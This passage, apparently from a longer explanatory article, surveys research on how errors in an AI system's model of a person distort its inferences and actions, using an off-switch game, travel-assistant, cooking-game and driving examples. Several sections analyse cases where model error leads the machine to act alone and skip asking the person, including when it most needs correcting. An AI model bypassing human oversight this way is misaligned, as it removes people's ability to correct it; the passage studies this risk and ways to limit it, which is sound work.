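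The human test favoured ROTE because the researchers had told the players which routine to act out. People choosing their own aims might follow scripts less closely, and the results hint at this. Forcing the programs into a strict list of states worked as well as any other format for the scripted characters, but a looser format worked better for human players. ROTE also beat its rivals in a larger test, which involved predicting which tool an agent would use next in a simulated household. However, the agents were language models doing chores, so that test provides no direct evidence about people.

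Two of ROTE's advantages would be useful in a game. First, its programs run quickly once written, so a machine could use them to simulate many steps ahead in little time. The first prediction takes longer than a simple imitator's because ROTE has to write the programs. Second, the programs transferred to new surroundings. After observing a scripted character for 20 steps on one grid, ROTE predicted the character's next ten actions on a different grid better than the competing methods did, without writing new programs.

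A script is less helpful when the machine changes the situation. If the traveller has always driven on wet days, ROTE might produce the program "if it is raining, drive". That program predicts well what she will do on the next wet day, but not whether she would take the train if the assistant booked her a taxi to the station. A program with utilities could at least compare the two options. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts only actions, not goals or beliefs, so an assistant that had to serve the traveller's goals would need another way to infer them.

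### Building a model for an unfamiliar situation

A model of a person can also fail because its designer left out something that turns out to matter. The traveller's program contains trains, cars and warnings, but no variable for a sprained ankle. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues propose that people cope with such surprises by building a small mental model for each new situation. Their computer implementation uses a language model to decide what is relevant and a probabilistic program to reason about it.

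The system takes a description of a situation, some observations and a question. In one example, teams of canoeists race each other, Val and Gale lose to Sam and Kay, and the question is how strong Sam is. The language model first translates each observation into a `condition` line and the question into a line that returns an answer. These lines refer to quantities, such as strength and speed, that the program has not yet defined. The language model then describes in words what else might matter and which quantities depend on which, such as a canoe's speed depending on the rowers' strength and effort. From this description it writes the missing definitions. At each stage it produces several candidates, scores them and passes on the best one. An ordinary inference algorithm then runs the finished program.

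The division of labour has a purpose. If *K* is everything a person knows, the ideal answer would condition on all of it, which is far too much computation. The system approximates it with a small model *M* made for the occasion:

P(answer | *M*) ≈ P(answer | situation, *K*).

The language model can draw on a very wide range of knowledge, but its answers may contradict one another. A probabilistic program combines the considerations it contains in a consistent way, but it can't add new ones by itself.

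Wong and colleagues compared the system with human judgements about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first experiment, the descriptions explained how the relevant quantities affected one another. In the second, participants had to work this out for themselves. In the third, the researchers added new facts to the stories, which they had asked other people to invent so as to change their predictions. In all three experiments, the system matched people's judgements better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned step by step.

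The third experiment is the most relevant to a human model, because the researchers couldn't have prepared the program for facts that other people invented later. But the participants were onlookers, like those who explained Alice's walk to the doughnut shop, and nobody compared the program's answers with real races. If a traveller mentions that she has sprained her ankle, a program built this way could add the distance from the station to her meeting as a reason to drive, but only her actual choice would show whether it gave that reason the right weight.

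## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

An error in the model of a person lowers the AI system's payoff only when it changes what the system does. For example, if an assistant's model gives a person's sprained ankle slightly too much weight but the assistant still makes the right booking, it loses nothing. When the error does change the system's action, the loss is the difference between the payoff the system could have got with an accurate model and the payoff it gets.

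In the off-switch example, the machine's average payoff was 2 if it acted alone and 10*q* − 4 if it asked the person, where *q* is the probability that she judges correctly. Overestimating *q* has very different effects from underestimating it.

| Person is right | Machine's estimate | Machine's choice | Average payoff | Best available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 55% | Acts alone | 2 | 5 | 3 |
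| 55% of the time | 90% | Asks | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Both estimates are wrong by 35 percentage points, but the machine loses six times as much by underrating the person as by overrating her. Asking and acting are equally good when *q* is 0.6. If an error puts the machine on the wrong side of that threshold, the loss is ten times the distance between the person's real *q* and 0.6. That distance is 0.3 in the first row and 0.05 in the second. The size of the error otherwise makes no difference. For example, a machine that estimates the 90% person at 61% loses nothing, while one that estimates her at 59% loses 3.

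Overrating a person's judgement can do more harm than underrating it. Suppose the AI's proposed action is good 95% of the time. Acting alone then gives an expected payoff of 9, and asking a person who is right with probability *q* gives 10*q* − 0.5, so asking is better only when *q* is above a threshold of 0.95. An AI that asks someone it overrates, who is right 55% of the time, loses 4 compared with acting alone. An AI that underrates a person who never errs, and so acts alone, loses only 0.5. A designer needs to know the threshold to tell which error to guard against.

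### How far a wrong model distorts the inferred aims

A machine that also uses the model to work out what the person wants can infer the wrong aims. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how wrong the inferred aims can be when the model is only slightly wrong. They measured the model's error by its divergence from the person, the extra log loss from predicting her with the model instead of her true program. For example, if a traveller takes the train 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is 0.037.

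The first result is that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can predict someone almost perfectly and still lead the machine to infer badly wrong aims. Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, and those with a low θ tend to pick low numbers. Someone picks 0.9, so the machine infers a high θ. But suppose people with a very low θ are also a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they pick from it only about one time in a thousand, so the model still predicts them well. The choice of 0.9 is nevertheless overwhelming evidence of a low θ.

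As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, this example is contrived, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the choice that the machine happened to observe. They rule out such cases by assuming that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the person's aims and has a single peak. Under that assumption,

average squared error in the aims ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence,

where *c* measures how sharply the probability peaks, and the average divergence covers the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the model's error therefore halves the largest possible error in the aims. The assumption is plausible for many choices, since raising the value of the train shouldn't make someone who already prefers it switch to the car. Hong and colleagues did find a simple navigation problem that violates it.

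They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the model and 0.8 for the person, the formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 20. By comparison, if a person always takes the same action and the model gives both actions equal probability, the divergence is just 0.69. The theory gives good reason to expect better models to help, but a designer can't use it to determine whether a given model is good enough.

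In simulations with several biases, the error in the inferred aims grew at most in proportion to the divergence. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's location, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitation into its human model. This is encouraging, but each change moved the model directly towards the behaviour it had to explain, whereas a real designer might correct one bias and leave another in place.

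Hong and colleagues also point out that, in some environments, small differences between a person's real and inferred rewards can have large effects when a system acts on the inferred ones. They therefore guarantee only the accuracy of the inferred rewards, not the resulting payoff.

### Errors that change the best action

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the model of the person would still let an observer with unlimited data find the right course of action. An observer who assumes that the person is perfectly rational has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. With a softmax model, the observer still identifies the best action if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often.

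Suppose a traveller ranks the train first, the bus second and the car third, but takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time because she keeps forgetting about the bus. A softmax observer correctly infers that she likes the train best, but wrongly infers that she prefers the car to the bus. If the train is cancelled, it will book the car. Skalse and Abate prove that a softmax observer can recover a person's whole ranking of possible plans if it is wrong about α, but not if it is wrong about anything else.

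None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions change the world. For example, suppose a traveller can take a slow bus now, worth 1, or wait for an express, worth 1.5. She halves the value of anything she has to wait for, so the express counts as 0.75 and she usually takes the slow bus. An observer who assumes that waiting reduces value by only 10% infers that the express is worth 0.75/0.9 = 0.83 to her. An assistant that uses this estimate and the same 10% reduction will put her on the slow bus, although the express's true value of 1.5 would still be 1.35 after that reduction.

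This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' limit on the effect of a wrong discount factor, because Skalse and Abate require exactly the same best actions. They expect an almost correct discount factor to give almost correct results, but don't prove it. Their finding is still a warning for practice because, as they note, researchers typically choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

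A bias can help an observer who models it correctly. If the car is worth 1, a perfectly rational traveller always takes the train whether the train is worth 1.1 or 5, so her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it. A softmax traveller with α = 1 takes the train 52% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so the observer can estimate the strength of her preference from how often she mistakenly takes the car.

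*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same effect with many other biases in simulation. In one task, a driver with one of four sets of aims had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her aims were, so an observer who knew how she planned had a log loss of 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 for guessing at random among the four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, so the observer's log loss fell to 0.690, about the same as for guessing between two possibilities.

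An observer who wrongly assumed softmax choice could do worse than one who ignored the person's behaviour, because a wrong model can produce confident mistakes. With two equally likely aims, giving each a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.69, while giving the true aim a probability of 5% has a log loss of 3. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too many steps away for her to consider. A softmax observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much more valuable to her.

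The observer didn't need to know the bias exactly. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or one form of short-sightedness in place of another, worked much better than assuming softmax. However, every simulated person had a single bias from a known list, whereas real people have several at once, and a designer first has to find out which ones matter.

### Mistaking a literal person for a teacher

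If a kitchen robot assumes that its user is teaching it, it can mistake her pause to answer the phone for a sign that she wants soup, and make the wrong dish. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares this mistake with the opposite one, in which the robot fails to recognize that someone is teaching it.

They call a person literal if she simply pursues her aims (H₀). The literal robot (R₀) makes its best response to her. A teaching person (H₁) adjusts her behaviour to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as the literal person did. Finally, the robot that expects teaching (R₁) makes its best response to the teaching person. If person and robot share a payoff U, then

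U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from one of the definitions. Together they imply that an AI system that expects a literal person to teach never does better, and can do worse, than one that takes a teacher literally.

Milli and Dragan checked this with data from 60 people in the coloured-tile experiment, where the robot had to work out which of three colours lost points. As expected, the robot designed for teachers did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with people who had been asked to teach, although its model predicted their actions more accurately.

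Only 70% of those people fitted the teaching model better than the literal one, which partly explains the shortfall. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This drop accounts for only part of the shortfall, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

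Milli and Dragan also show that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring aims. Here is their numerical example in terms of nine travellers and what each looked up before leaving:

| | Train times | Map | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the train (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Want to drive (6 people) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A uses exactly these frequencies. Model B wrongly has drivers looking at a map two thirds of the time and looking up parking one third of the time, so it predicts their actions less well. Suppose the assistant starts with equal probabilities for the train and the car. Under model A, looking at a map is no evidence either way. Under model B, it raises the probability that the person wants to drive to 2/3, and two of the three people who looked at a map did want to drive. The product of the probabilities assigned to all nine people's true aims is higher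 under B (0.148) than under A (0.125).

This happens because the assistant's prior is also wrong, and B's error partly cancels the error in the prior. With the correct prior of 2/3 for driving, A scores 0.148 and B scores 0.128. A designer who improves one part of a model should therefore test the inferences as well as the predictions.

### A cooking game

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game Overcooked to test how a wrong human model affects cooperation with real people. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. Both receive 20 points for each soup. The five kitchens pose different problems, such as a cramped room where the cooks collide or a divided one where neither can serve a soup alone.

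Programs that play games such as Go often learn by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. In effect, they assume that a person will play as they do. This mistake can be harmless in a strictly competitive game. In Carroll and colleagues' illustration, a machine chooses a move that will earn at least 3 points against a perfect opponent, and earns 7 when the person blunders. In a cooperative game, it chooses a move that would earn 8 with a perfect partner, but earns only 1 when the person makes a mistake.

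The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two imitation programs on separate halves of the data. They used one as the human model when training an agent, and the other as a stand-in for a person when testing it. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. An agent trained with the human model did considerably better. It still scored lower than an agent trained with the stand-in itself, and this difference shows the effect of the remaining error in the human model.

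With real people, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in most kitchens, and significantly higher in some. The advantage was smaller than with the stand-in, whose actions the model predicted much more accurately. Even a fairly poor model of people usually worked better than assuming they would play like the agent.

A planning program was more sensitive to errors. It did well with an exact model of its partner, but with an inexact one it could do much worse because the two cooks got stuck. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers had removed all randomness from the planner's human model. That probably made the problem worse, because such a planner prepares only for the predicted move.

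Later researchers tried to avoid collecting human data. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) mentions one such method, Fictitious Co-Play, in which an agent trains with a pool of other agents. The designer still makes assumptions about people when choosing the pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how such an agent failed with a person who disliked onions and wanted to make tomato soup. The agent ignored her plan and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The paper's remedy is to include partners with varied preferences in the pool, even preferences that score badly in the game.

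In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents trained by different methods. In one kitchen, the paper's own agent, CoMeDi, was the only one to score higher than an expert human partner. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045), so this is weak evidence that CoMeDi outperforms human partners.

Later work, such as *BCR-DRL* (2024), still used Carroll and colleagues' imitation programs as substitutes for people. These programs make testing easier, but an agent that does well with them may only have learned to suit their quirks. Studies with human players are a better test. In *CooT* (2025), for example, each person cooked with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

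### Structured and learned models

The imitation programs in the cooking game learned to copy actions without representing anyone's aims. A designer could instead assume that the person has aims and use the data only to estimate them. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared these approaches as the amount of data grew.

In the simulation, a robot car is ahead of a human driver, and two trucks block the centre and right lanes. The robot does best by merging left in front of the driver, who will make room. The structured model assumes that she cares about making progress, avoiding other cars and staying in her lane, and learns how much weight she gives each. The learned model is a neural network that predicts her movements without these assumptions. Both models started with data from her driving alone, which didn't show how she reacts to another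 car.

The structured model needed the least data when its assumptions were correct. The network didn't appear to improve with more data of the usual kind, or even with data from the robot's own drives. It improved only when the training data included drives in which the robot already behaved optimally, which a real designer wouldn't have. The network needed examples of how the driver responded to a confident merge, and a robot that didn't predict she would make room had no reason to try one.

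The structured model remained useful when Swamy and colleagues deliberately violated its assumptions, and it transferred better to new situations. They attribute part of this to luck, because its wrong predictions happened to work well with a robot that planned only a short way ahead. In an earlier version of the task, where the robot had to make a driver move out of its lane, most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. Every test used a simulated driver, so the results may not hold for real drivers, who could violate the assumptions in other ways.

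In the slides *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan describes choosing a model as drawing a boundary within the set of all possible behaviour. A wide boundary will probably include what people do, but the machine needs a lot of data to rule out everything else. A narrow one, such as softmax choice with unknown aims, needs less data, but if real people fall outside it, more data won't correct the error. Dragan proposes starting with the narrow set and widening it in particular directions, for instance by allowing for people who misunderstand how the machine they are steering moves. Her curves of reward against data have no numbers, but the results with gambles described earlier fit this picture, since psychological theories did better with little data and a neural network did better with a lot.

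### Why past accuracy is not enough

A model that has predicted people well may stop doing so when a machine starts using it to choose actions. One reason is that the machine picks the action with the highest predicted payoff, and that prediction can be high because the model overrates the action. Suppose ten actions each have a true payoff of 1, and the model independently overrates or underrates each by 0.5 with equal probability. Its errors average zero, but 99.9% of the time the machine will choose an overrated action, with a predicted payoff of 1.5.

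The sales agent described earlier could make a much larger mistake of this kind. It earned the most, an average of 7.05, by charging 8 for an item that the customer valued at 10. Suppose its designer allows for careless customers by assuming that one in 25 chooses at random. This hardly affects predictions at prices from 5 to 9, where all the data come from. But the model now predicts that 2% of customers will buy whatever the price, so it predicts average earnings of 20 at a price of 1,000. The agent will therefore charge as much as it can, and nobody will buy.

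Errors also accumulate when a machine plans several steps ahead. Swamy and colleagues note that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, which takes the simulation into situations so unlike the data that every later prediction is wrong too. It would average 0.5 wrong predictions over 10 steps and 4.2 over 30. If mistakes did not affect later predictions, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.3.

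The model can also be wrong because people change their behaviour in response to the machine. Suppose the sales agent lowers its price from 8 to 6 whenever a customer refuses. Its model, fitted when prices were fixed, predicts that 88% of customers will buy at 8 and most of the others at 6, for an average revenue of 7.75 per customer. Once customers learn that refusing lowers the price, they all refuse the first offer, and the average falls to 5.89.

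Collecting new data helps with both problems, but less reliably with the second. If the agent tries a price of 1,000 and sells nothing, that finding will stay true. If it learns that customers now refuse first offers and stops lowering its price, they will eventually stop refusing, and the new data will be out of date too. The model can predict this only if it includes what customers believe about the agent, as the nested programs do. Adaptation can also help, as when a person learns to work around an assistant's weaknesses.

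### Limiting the damage

A designer who doesn't trust any single model can give the machine several. If the machine in the off-switch game assigns equal probability to the person being right 90% of the time and 55% of the time, asking is worth 3.25, so it asks. It asks whenever the 90% model's probability is above 1/7. This protects against underrating a competent person, but only if one of the models is close to the truth.

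Suppose she is right 70% of the time, and the machine sees 100 of her judgements, 70 of them correct. This record is about 42,000 times more probable under the 55% model than under the 90% model. The machine therefore becomes almost certain that the 55% model is correct and acts alone, which gives it 2 instead of the 3 it would get by asking. Before it had any data, it would have made the better choice and asked her. Updating on evidence favours the model on the list that best fits the data, but that model can still be on the wrong side of the threshold for asking.

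A machine that plans for the worst case doesn't need to give each model a probability. It chooses the action whose payoff is highest under the model least favourable to that action. If it knows only that *q* lies between 0.55 and 0.9, asking could give as little as 1.5, so it acts alone for 2. This rule makes the machine ignore the person because she might be incompetent, which most people would not call cautious. Another rule minimises the most the machine could lose by choosing the wrong action. Acting alone could give 3 less than asking, while asking could give only 0.5 less than acting alone, so under this rule the machine asks.

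The machine can also check whether its model fits. Dragan suggests treating α as unknown and inferring it along with the person's aims. If someone seems very irrational under every aim the machine considers, it should suspect the model. Suppose an assistant starts with a 0.9 probability that α is 3 and a 0.1 probability that it is 0, and is sure that the traveller values the train at 2 and the car at 1. After she drives twice, the probability that α is 0 rises to 0.93, and the estimated chance that she will drive next time rises from 9% to 47%. The assistant doesn't know about her ankle, but it is no longer confident that she will take the train.

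This check can't detect a wrong model that fits her behaviour perfectly, as with the two women at the gym. It can also make a machine with an off switch more dangerous. In that game, a low α meant that the person's judgement was poor and the machine should act without her. If α is low because the model fits badly, the machine will act without her when it most needs correcting. The designer should therefore keep separate estimates of how reliable she is and how well the model fits.

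Continued feedback can correct errors that nobody foresaw, provided the machine acts in ways that let it receive feedback. A machine that overrates the person asks her, sees how often she is wrong, and can correct its estimate, but one that underrates her acts alone and never finds out. The designer can prevent this by making the machine ask occasionally even when asking looks like the worse choice. If it believes that she is right 55% of the time, it expects to lose 0.5 with each question, or 10 over 20 questions. Over those 20 questions, someone who is right 90% of the time would give about 18 correct answers, compared with 11 for someone who is right 55% of the time. If she turns out to be right 90% of the time, the machine gains 3 on every later decision, so it would recover even a loss of 10 after four decisions. This assumes that the machine eventually learns whether each answer was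 right, and that no single wrong answer does lasting harm.
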